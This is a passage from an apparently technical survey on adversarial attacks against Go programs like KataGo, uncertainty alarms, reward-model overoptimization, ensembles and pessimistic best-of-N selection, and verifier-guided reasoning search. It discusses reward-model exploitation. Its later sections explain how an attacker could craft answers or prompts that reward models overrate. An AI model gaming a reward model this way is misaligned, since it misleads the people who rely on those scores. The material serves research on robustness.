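The last signal is a change in the preferred move as the search runs more simulations. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) fix a maximum number of simulations and treat the move values at that point as correct. They call a position uncertain after n simulations if, at that point or later, the search prefers a move whose final value is below the best by more than a small tolerance. Suppose the maximum is 6,400 simulations, the final values are 0.60 for move A, 0.59 for B and 0.45 for C, and the tolerance is 0.02. If the search prefers C for the first 300 simulations and then alternates between A and B, the position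 is uncertain only during those 300.

In 19-by-19 Go, more than 62 percent of positions were settled after a single simulation, and the average was 692 out of 6,400.

These signals would probably work well against the passing attack on KataGo. The policy favours passing, but a few simulations are enough to turn the search away from it, so the divergence rises and the preferred move changes.

### Why a shared mistake gives no signal

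Training reduces these disagreements because the network learns from its own searches and games. Policy, value and search come to agree on familiar kinds of position, even if a better player would disagree with all three.

In the earlier ring example, the raw value was 99 percent and the searched value 98.9 percent, a gap too small to notice. If the policy also favours the losing move, the search keeps selecting it and the divergence between them stays near zero. Lan and colleagues' definition has the same limitation, because a mistake that survives all 6,400 simulations counts as certainty.

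Detecting such a mistake requires a reference from outside the program, such as the exact solution of a small game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares programs with exact solutions of Connect Four and of Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid. An improved training method produced perfect play on one Chomp board, but in Connect Four it only delayed the first mistake. Full-sized Go has not been solved, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

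### When the policy is right and the value is wrong

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) also used solved games, and checked every legal position in tic-tac-toe. Many of AlphaZero's raw values were wrong, mostly in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Sometimes the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Search still produced perfect play, so these errors did not show in the program's results.

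Policy–value misalignment is the divergence between the search's move probabilities and a second set based on the network's values. In the second set, each move's probability is proportional to e^v, where v is the network's value for the position the move leads to.

In two larger games, a trained AlphaZero repeatedly played its least favoured move against itself, which led to positions neglected in its training. A modified AlphaZero was then tested on the endgame positions where the original's squared value error was above 1, out of a maximum of 4. During training, the modified version sometimes chooses moves by value alone, and it also learns from rotated, reflected or colour-swapped boards that the network scores inconsistently.

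| Game | Positions | Value error, original | Value error, modified | Misalignment, original | Misalignment, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The comparison favours the modified version because it uses positions that AlphaZero had misjudged. However, three separately trained AlphaZero networks had made large errors in the tic-tac-toe positions, so retraining AlphaZero would probably not have fixed these errors.

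Misalignment would still be a poor warning signal. Values between −1 and 1 can't make one move more than about 7.4 times as probable as another, so if one move wins and nine lose, a search that always picks the winner has a misalignment of 0.80 even when every value is correct. With one winning move among 250, the misalignment is about 3.5. In Grupen and colleagues' full check of tic-tac-toe, a version of AlphaZero trained from random positions made almost no large value errors but had higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero.

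### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for small changes to a position that make a program with little search blunder but barely alter a stronger search's evaluation. They took Go positions from game records and added one or two stones where they made no real difference. KataGo with 800 simulations provided the reference evaluation, and its estimated chance of winning could change by at most 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target program had played well in the original position but now chose a move that lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

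The table gives the percentage of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which they found at least one such position.

| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 21 | 68 |

The attack could choose from roughly 600,000 altered positions per game, so these figures don't mean that KataGo usually fails when someone adds a stone. But they show how a small search can repeat the policy's mistake. In one example, the right move captured a large group, but the move's prior was so low that 50 simulations were not enough to reveal its value. The prior–search divergence would probably be small in such a position, because the visits follow the prior.

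Extending the search to 800 simulations would often change the preferred move and so raise an alarm, but not always. The examiner sometimes made the same mistake, so Lan and colleagues also made it search the best move from the original position as a hint.

They also found that the network relied too much on the latest move. When they averaged its policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate against the network without search fell from 84 to 58 percent with one stone and from 100 to 89 percent with two. A large difference between the policies for the two orderings could serve as a warning.

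An opponent can't normally create these positions. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move, and that an attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a game towards the positions they found.

### Does the alarm come in time?

The cyclic attack is a harder test because the adversary reaches its positions by legal play. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In Wang and colleagues' samples, the last chance to save the ring came six to eight moves before the capture on average, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would tend to come five to seven moves too late.

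It can come much later than that. In one of the Go expert's games against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer be saved by move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237.

KataGo's forecasts sometimes swing sharply near the end. In one randomly chosen game, they swung between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. Swings like these would trigger an alarm, but the alarm helps only if KataGo can still save the ring.

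Longer search can change the program's move while the game can still be saved. In most of the ten last-chance positions described earlier, KataGo dropped its losing move when it searched about thirty times as much. But the program couldn't detect which move was its last chance, so it would have to search that much on every move. Even a billion visits didn't expose the deeper traps.

Other signals may give earlier warning. The forecasts from the adversary's value network were less confident than KataGo's and changed more gradually. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on boards with complete and broken rings, and found that a few channels in one late layer responded very differently. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. A monitor on these channels might detect the ring when it closes, long before the capture, but whoever built the monitor would already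 have to know about the attack.

### Returning to uncertain positions in training

A warning that comes too late to prevent a loss can still improve training, because the program can replay the position. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* by branching self-play games at uncertain positions. They found that search left the policy's best move unchanged in 62 percent of positions. When deeper search did change it, the new move was among the top three runners-up 79 percent of the time, so they use runners-up to start the branches.

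Cheng and colleagues choose where to branch by estimating the label change rate, which is how often the result changes when the program replays the game from the same position. If the program wins with probability p, two independent games from that position have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent in an even position and about 2 percent when p is 0.99. Their estimates had a typical error of 0.02.

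Ten variations per game worked best. The method improved sample efficiency (how much the program learns from a given amount of play) by 58.5 percent early in training on 9-by-9 Go and by 47.3 percent late in training on the full board.

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* describes a network that learns to find positions where the program's evaluation differs most from the game's actual result. Restarting self-play from these positions gained 77 Elo over AlphaZero on average across three games. It also raised a well-trained 9-by-9 Go program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 percent.

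Both methods take their results from self-play, where both sides may miss that a ring is in danger, so the methods would be unlikely to return to such a position. The label change rate is also highest in balanced positions, including ones the network evaluates well.

### False alarms

Search overrules the policy in more than a third of positions, according to Cheng and colleagues' figures, so a designer has to set a threshold for how large a disagreement must be to trigger a warning. Even a threshold that ordinary positions rarely cross will produce many false alarms over a whole game.

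Suppose the program makes 100 moves per game and the alarm fires wrongly on 2 percent of them, an average of two false alarms per game. If these are independent, the chance of at least one in a game is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If they come in clusters, they would affect fewer games. To limit independent false alarms to 5 percent of games, the designer would need a rate of about one in 2,000 moves, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more real errors.

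Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how common attacks are. If one game in 1,000 involves an attacker and the alarm catches every attack, about one in 870 games with an alarm involves an attacker. That share rises to more than half if half of all games involve an attacker.

### What to do when the alarm fires

The simplest response is to search longer. Raising 2 percent of moves from 1,600 to 500,000 visits would increase the total amount of search about sevenfold. This could be worthwhile, because 500,000 visits exposed most of the short ring traps. Longer search might also help against an attack that Tseng and colleagues found. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but weakened with more search.

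A program can free up computation for longer searches in some positions by stopping early in others. Lan and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a search had settled, and tested the method in NoGo. One version could use up to 4,000 simulations but averaged 1,584, and it won 61.4 percent of games against a version that always used 1,600. In a ring position, however, the search would look settled, so the same method might stop early.

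Another response is to play safe, for example by defending a large group instead of gaining points elsewhere. This barely lowers the chance of winning when the program is far ahead, as KataGo was in many of the ring games. Wang and colleagues saw something similar by accident. As the adversary trained, its win rate against an early KataGo network fell, apparently because that network made many defensive moves when it was ahead and some of them happened to save its groups. An unnecessary defensive move can lose a close game. If each one lowers the chance of winning by a percentage point, two false alarms per game would make a program about 14 Elo weaker than an otherwise equal opponent. The rule for choosing a safe move also can't rely on KataGo's evaluator, which already rates the ring as safe.

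The program could also hand the decision to a person. People find the different forms of the ring attack about equally easy to defend against, as Tseng and colleagues note, whereas KataGo has to learn to defend against each form almost separately. But most alarms would be false, and in those positions the person would probably choose a worse move than the program. Subtle errors are also hard to confirm. In Lan and colleagues' tests, amateurs who saw the better move recognised all the mistakes made by networks without search, but only 70 percent of those made with search. If each game had two false alarms and the person spent five minutes on each, 1,000 games would take about 167 hours of the person's time.

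## Reward-model ensembles and pessimistic best-of-N selection

Language models often use a much simpler search than Go programs do. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N complete answers to a prompt, scores each one with a reward model and returns the answer with the highest score. This is a tree search one step deep, in which the answers are the leaves, the reward model is the evaluator and the backup is a maximum. The search finds the reward model's errors even without an opponent, because each extra answer is another chance to draw one with a badly inflated score.

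A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

### Overoptimization

Selecting more strongly for an imperfect score tends to improve the answers at first. Beyond some point, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first systematic measurements of this in 2023. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), Gao's team used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive. The gold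 model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then graded the answers that the proxies scored highly.

The curves plot both scores against the strength of selection, measured by how far the selected answers diverge from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-N, this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.4 for N = 12,500. As selection gets stronger, the proxy's score keeps rising, while the gold score typically rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

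### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste and colleagues tried to prevent the fall with ensembles of reward models. They compared three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance. The example below uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in their experiments. Five reward models score three answers, and only the first answer is good.

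| | Sound answer | Off-topic answer | Long answer that misses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 4.9 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 1.7 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Worst case | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | −0.71 | 1.49 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the off-topic one because of a single faulty member, while the other two rules pick the sound one. When the long answer is added, all three rules pick it because every member overrates it.

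The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a designer has to choose λ to suit the models. The worst-case rule has no such setting, but it requires scores that are comparable between members. The training comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a member could add 3 to all of those scores and fit the data just as well. Its score would then rarely be the lowest, so it would hardly ever prevent an answer from being selected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

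### Different seeds, similar errors

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a reward model with 7 billion served as the gold standard. The main tests used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to reflect roughly how often human annotators disagree.

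At N = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30 percent higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were correct, and about 75 percent higher when a quarter of them were wrong. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization at any N tested, but the mean rule did with the noisy labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues examined whether changing the seed only at fine-tuning makes the ensemble members different enough. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

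On ordinary test data, these 25 models performed about equally well. On a Reddit summarisation task, the largest ones matched human preferences 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries or dialogue replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining tended to overrate its choice too, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. This gap remained in the larger models.

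Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues.

Some errors remained even when the members of an ensemble had different pretraining. Every member of one ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models to score well. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Changing the seed is unlikely to remove a bias that comes from the preference data.

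Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-N. Their results may look better than those of Eisenstein and colleagues partly because the two studies labelled their data differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and grade the answers, so any flaw in its preferences counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons as labels. Their main grader was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so they checked its results with a separate language model that had not been trained on that data.

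In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) make the ensemble members differ by training each on its own share of the data. Their method, PEPO, trains several versions of a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any version gives it, apart from a correction for each version and prompt. Suppose one version gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The lowest values are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. Without the correction, the final probabilities are about 77, 8 and 15 percent, so answers that only one version favours become unlikely.

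Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of prompts and answers, the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover one good strategy, rather than every possible strategy. PEPO improved on the standard form of this training in tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, its ensemble members are small modifications of one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. Splitting the data also doesn't help if the annotators' biases appear in every part.

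Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this is true even when the members differ only in small added layers. Pretraining every member separately takes far more of both, which is a reason to look for methods that work with a single reward model.

### Why more answers can make the choice worse

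In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse selection with a reward model that is accurate on average but wrong about some rare answers. They measure its accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², over the answers the language model typically gives to the prompt.

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1. One time in a thousand, the language model gives a worthless answer that the reward model scores at 1, while all its other answers get correct scores below 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001. But best-of-N selection returns a worthless answer whenever the N samples include one, which happens about 1 percent of the time for N = 10, 63 percent for N = 1,000, and almost always for N = 8,192.

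More answers also make it more likely that a good one is available. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen answer falls short of what a better strategy would achieve. For quality between 0 and 1, and without constants and a logarithm, the bound is

C/N + √(N · ε²).

C measures coverage, or how readily the language model produces the better strategy's answers. It is the strategy's probability of giving an answer divided by the language model's, averaged over the strategy's answers. If the strategy always gives an answer that the language model gives 2 percent of the time, C is 50.

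The first term falls as N grows and the second rises, so the bound is smallest at an intermediate N. Even at that N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. The best loss that any method can guarantee is roughly √C · ε. Cutting ε to an eighth would therefore cut the best-of-N bound to a quarter, but the best achievable bound to an eighth. The best N can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a designer may be unable to find it.

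### Limiting the strength of selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has separate settings for the number of answers and the strength of selection. It draws N answers, scores them and calculates a cutoff. It then picks at random from the answers that score above the cutoff, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it. The designer chooses a number β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff so that the average excess over all N answers equals β, where answers below the cutoff count as zero.

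Suppose ten answers include one that scores 1.0, two that score 0.9 and seven that score 0.5. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.6, because the top three scores exceed it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which averages 0.1 across all ten answers. The algorithm returns the top answer 40 percent of the time and each of the next two 30 percent of the time. With β = 0.01, it would always return the top answer, as best-of-N does.

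This method also limits how much selection can raise an answer's probability. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than about 11 times as likely as it was in the language model. The worthless answer that appears once in a thousand draws therefore has at most about a 1 percent chance of being returned, even if the system draws 8,192 answers. The limit applies equally to good answers, so if the only correct answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the algorithm will rarely return it.

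With the right β and enough answers, the method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. For any fixed β, drawing more answers can't raise the loss above a fixed bound, although accuracy may still decline if the loss starts below that bound. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which the designer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three problem sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college-level mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). The table shows how much selecting from 8,192 answers changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model. Each change is a percentage of the model's accuracy without selection, so 100 would mean twice as many correct answers. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

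| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | 4.2 | −20.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 22.5 | 25.4 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Llama-RM | 58.3 | 57.3 | 133.1 | 129.6 |
| Armo-RM | 63.7 | 53.2 | 102.1 | 91.4 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N was worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With the largest, best-of-N was better than no selection, but pessimism reduced the improvement. On the MMLU questions, the differences between the methods were within the margins of error.

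The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because it used the best β but a fixed N. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N did about as well when they also tuned N. They suggest this is because each answer in these tests is either right or wrong, where their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism restrains all rare answers, including those the reward model scores correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. Their method, caution, keeps the best-of-N rule but subtracts a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar answer.

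Caution adapts random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar an answer is, using the first ten layers of the reward model in place of the random network. A smaller predictor network learns to reproduce those layers' output on the language model's answers to training problems, without being told which answers are correct. When the system later chooses between answers, it penalizes each one by the predictor's squared error. Yu and colleagues put scores and penalties on the same scale and vary the weight between them, where 0 uses only the reward model and 1 uses only the penalty. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.8 worked best.

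The choice of network to copy made a large difference. At N = 512, caution reached 81.0 percent on GSM8K, while copying a randomly initialised network reached at most 74.9 percent at any weight. Predictors that copied the reward model more accurately did slightly worse, apparently because they also copied it well on unfamiliar answers. Vadocz had a similar problem in Tak.

In the main tests, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. This reward model shares the name OASST with the one in the table above but is built on a different base model. The predictor trained only on GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512, the largest N tested.

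| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 percentage points, leaving it only slightly below its peak. On MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. The reward model was too unreliable on these problems for the penalty to correct it.

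Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from formatting. The prompt asks for the final number in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easy problems give the right number in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong, incorrectly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might achieve part of this improvement.

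Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a highly simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers, or features, drawn from a normal distribution, and its true quality is a weighted sum of certain familiar features. The reward model scores these features correctly but adds an error that depends on the others. The predictor trains on data that contain only the familiar features, so its copying error measures how much an answer departs from them. With a large enough network and a suitable penalty, caution's advantage grows in proportion to √(ln N), and the share of the best available quality that it loses shrinks to zero.

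In this setting, best-of-N doesn't get worse as N grows. If the error varies as much as the true quality, best-of-N averages 71 percent of the best available quality at any N. By the earlier figures for the largest of N normal draws, that is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for N = 100 and 2.29 for N = 1,000. So the theorem explains why a penalty could help, but not why accuracy falls in the experiments. In practice, the predictor also trains on ordinary answers from the language model, which may already contain the features that mislead the reward model.

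A 2025 method by Khalaf and colleagues, which limits the divergence from the language model's usual answers, has brought less benefit. Yu and colleagues report that it improved little on best-of-N. They suggest that best-of-N already keeps this divergence low, since it grows only with the logarithm of N.

### Answers and prompts written to deceive

In all the best-of-N experiments above, a language model wrote the answers without trying to fool the reward model, and Yu and colleagues leave adversarial prompts to future work. The closest evidence on attackers comes from reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise its score and can therefore find reward-model errors that ordinary answers would rarely trigger. Coste and colleagues found that the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization in this training, but eliminated it only when combined with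 a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training amplified the errors that all the ensemble members shared. An attacker has no reason to stay close to the language model's usual answers, so ensembles would probably protect less well against attackers than they do in ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose an attacker can write one of the 1,000 candidate answers that a system collects. If the system uses a single reward model, the attacker needs text that this model scores above all the other candidates. If it uses the lowest score from an ensemble, the attacker needs text that every member overrates, such as the long answer in the earlier example. If it uses Caution, the attacker needs text that is both overrated and familiar. An attacker with copies of the reward model and the predictor could search for such text by maximising the score after the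 penalty.

InferenceTimePessimism protects differently, by limiting the chance of selecting any one answer, even the top-scoring one. If the attacker's answer scores 1.0, the other 999 score 0.5 and β is 0.1, the algorithm returns the attacker's answer 0.6 percent of the time, whereas best-of-N always returns it. This makes exploitation harder as long as the attacker can supply only a few answers. An attacker who supplied 100 of the 1,000 answers would succeed 55 percent of the time.

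An attacker who writes the prompt may not need to supply any answers. If the prompt makes the language model produce a worthless answer in a tenth of its draws, and the reward model scores that answer at 1, the risk is again about 55 percent. The theoretical guarantee also weakens, because it depends on the reward model's error for that prompt, not its average error over ordinary prompts. Here ε is at least 0.32, so even with ideal coverage the guarantee allows a loss of about a third of the full quality range, ignoring constant factors.

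## Language-model reasoning guided by uncertain verifiers

Best-of-N selection scores only complete answers, so it can use as much computation on an answer that goes wrong in its first line as on a correct one. A language model can instead search over reasoning steps. It proposes several next steps, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search continues from those with the highest scores.

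The usual procedure is beam search. At each step, the search starts with K partial solutions and keeps the b that the verifier scores highest. It then samples K/b continuations of each from the language model, which brings the total back to K. The verifier may be a value model, which estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, or a process reward model (PRM), which rates the correctness of the steps so far.

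Unlike MCTS, beam search never returns to a path it has dropped. Suppose a model must find the original price of a shirt that costs 40 dollars after a 20 percent discount. The correct answer is 50 dollars. The model proposes four first steps, and the search keeps two.

| First step | Answer it leads to | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: The sale price is 80 percent of the original | 50 | 0.60 |
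| B: Twenty percent of 40 is 8 | 48 | 0.70 |
| C: The original is 120 percent of 40 | 48 | 0.65 |
| D: The discount was 20 dollars | 60 | 0.20 |

The search keeps B and C, so it can't reach the right answer however accurate the later scores are. Underrating a single step was enough to remove every correct path, and a score of 0.90 for A would have prevented this. Repeated sampling, which draws complete answers, doesn't have this problem. If the model starts a quarter of its answers with A and finishes those correctly, a set of eight answers includes a correct one about 90 percent of the time.

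### Where guided search loses its lead

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. Yu, Li and Wang trained a value model and a process reward model from each of two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is correct.

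When each method produced only one solution, PRM-guided search beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. Repeated sampling overtook it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, but search generated eight candidate steps for each step it kept, so it would probably have lost its lead sooner if both had used equal computation.

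The table shows the search's coverage minus repeated sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest. For the last column, the training data contained only problems from Levels 1 to 4.

| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
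| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined value-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They completed each candidate several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, the model had produced viable candidates at some step, but the verifier ranked all of them too low to be kept. In the rest, the model had produced no viable candidates.

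Giving the verifier more candidates didn't solve this. With up to 256 first steps, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the verifier got little better at keeping one and sometimes got worse. Suppose 5 percent of wrong steps score higher than any correct step. A set of 64 wrong steps would include about 3 of these, but a set of 256 would include about 13, enough to fill all eight places.

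Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect mathematically. A search that keeps w paths is ruined only if w dead ends outscore every viable path, so a single dead end is enough when the search keeps one path. But similar paths often share an error, so their method balances high scores against diversity. For example, if two near paraphrases score 0.90 and 0.89 and a path that takes a different approach scores 0.80, a search that keeps two paths might choose those scoring 0.90 and 0.80. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary PRM-guided search, without retraining.

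Even choosing paths almost at random can help. Yu and colleagues drew each path with a probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). At a temperature of 10, a path scored at 1 is only about 11 percent more likely to be drawn than one scored at 0. On MATH, this kept at least one viable path 6.1 percentage points more often than taking the top scorers. They tested this on candidates that the ordinary search had already produced, so the result doesn't show that a search guided this way throughout would solve more problems.

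High coverage is most useful when something, such as a proof checker, can recognise the correct solution. Otherwise the system still has to choose an answer without knowing which is correct. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared the accuracy of the final choice on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent, beam search about 72 and MCTS 71.2. The differences were not statistically significant, although the tree searches generated substantially more text. The eight sampled answers included a correct one for 79.8 percent of problems, so the verifier also made errors in best-of-8, passing over a correct answer on about 7 percent of problems.

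The PRM's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can use the later, more reliable scores, whereas beam search also relies on the early ones. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model with one PRM, though they expect verifiers with similar faults to give similar results.

### Replacing a score with a distribution

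The team behind the scaling study also proposed a remedy. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, replaced the value model's single score with a distribution that should be wide for unfamiliar partial solutions. Each draw from the distribution is

v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ,

where x is the language model's internal representation of the partial solution and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. The first term is the ordinary score. The second adds a random deviation. W₀ is random and fixed, and training adjusts W to cancel it. On familiar partial solutions the two nearly cancel, so the draws lie close together. On unfamiliar ones W₀ still has an effect, and the draws spread out.

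This amounts to an ensemble of ten final layers on one shared network. It adds very little computation, but any mistake in x affects all ten layers.

To choose which paths to keep, the search draws one value for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest value. It repeats this until it has b different candidates. If it reaches a limit on attempts first, it fills the remaining places at random. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the probability of choosing an option roughly matches the probability that it is the best.

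Suppose the distribution for A in the shirt problem has a standard deviation of 0.20, and those for the other three steps have 0.05. If the draws are independent, A has the highest value about 30 percent of the time. Ordinary beam search would always drop A, but here it is one of the two steps kept about 70 percent of the time, because when B is kept, the other step is usually A.

The table shows coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, in percent.

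| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Search with a single score | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Search with a distribution | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

With one solution, the random draws hurt performance because they sometimes replace the best candidate with a worse one. With 16 solutions, the new search recovers the coverage that ordinary guidance lost, but it only matches repeated sampling and generates several times as many steps.

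Some of the improvement may come from randomness rather than from the uncertainty estimate. Yu and colleagues calculated each candidate's chance of being the best and always kept the highest, which did worse than sampling. Adding one standard deviation to each score and taking the top candidates did worse than ignoring uncertainty. They didn't compare their method with random selection based on ordinary scores, although such selection had helped in their earlier work.

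The paper reports that the method helps little on MATH, where the value model is too inaccurate. Like the penalties described earlier, the method doesn't address cases where the value model is confident but wrong.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without training a new verifier. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units, and leaves it on while the PRM scores a step repeatedly. Each pass gives a slightly different score. The average serves as the estimate and the variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

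In one example, the process reward model (PRM) gives a step with a calculation error a score of 0.85 and a correct step a score of 0.76. The variance is 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, so the standard deviations are about 0.18 and 0.03.

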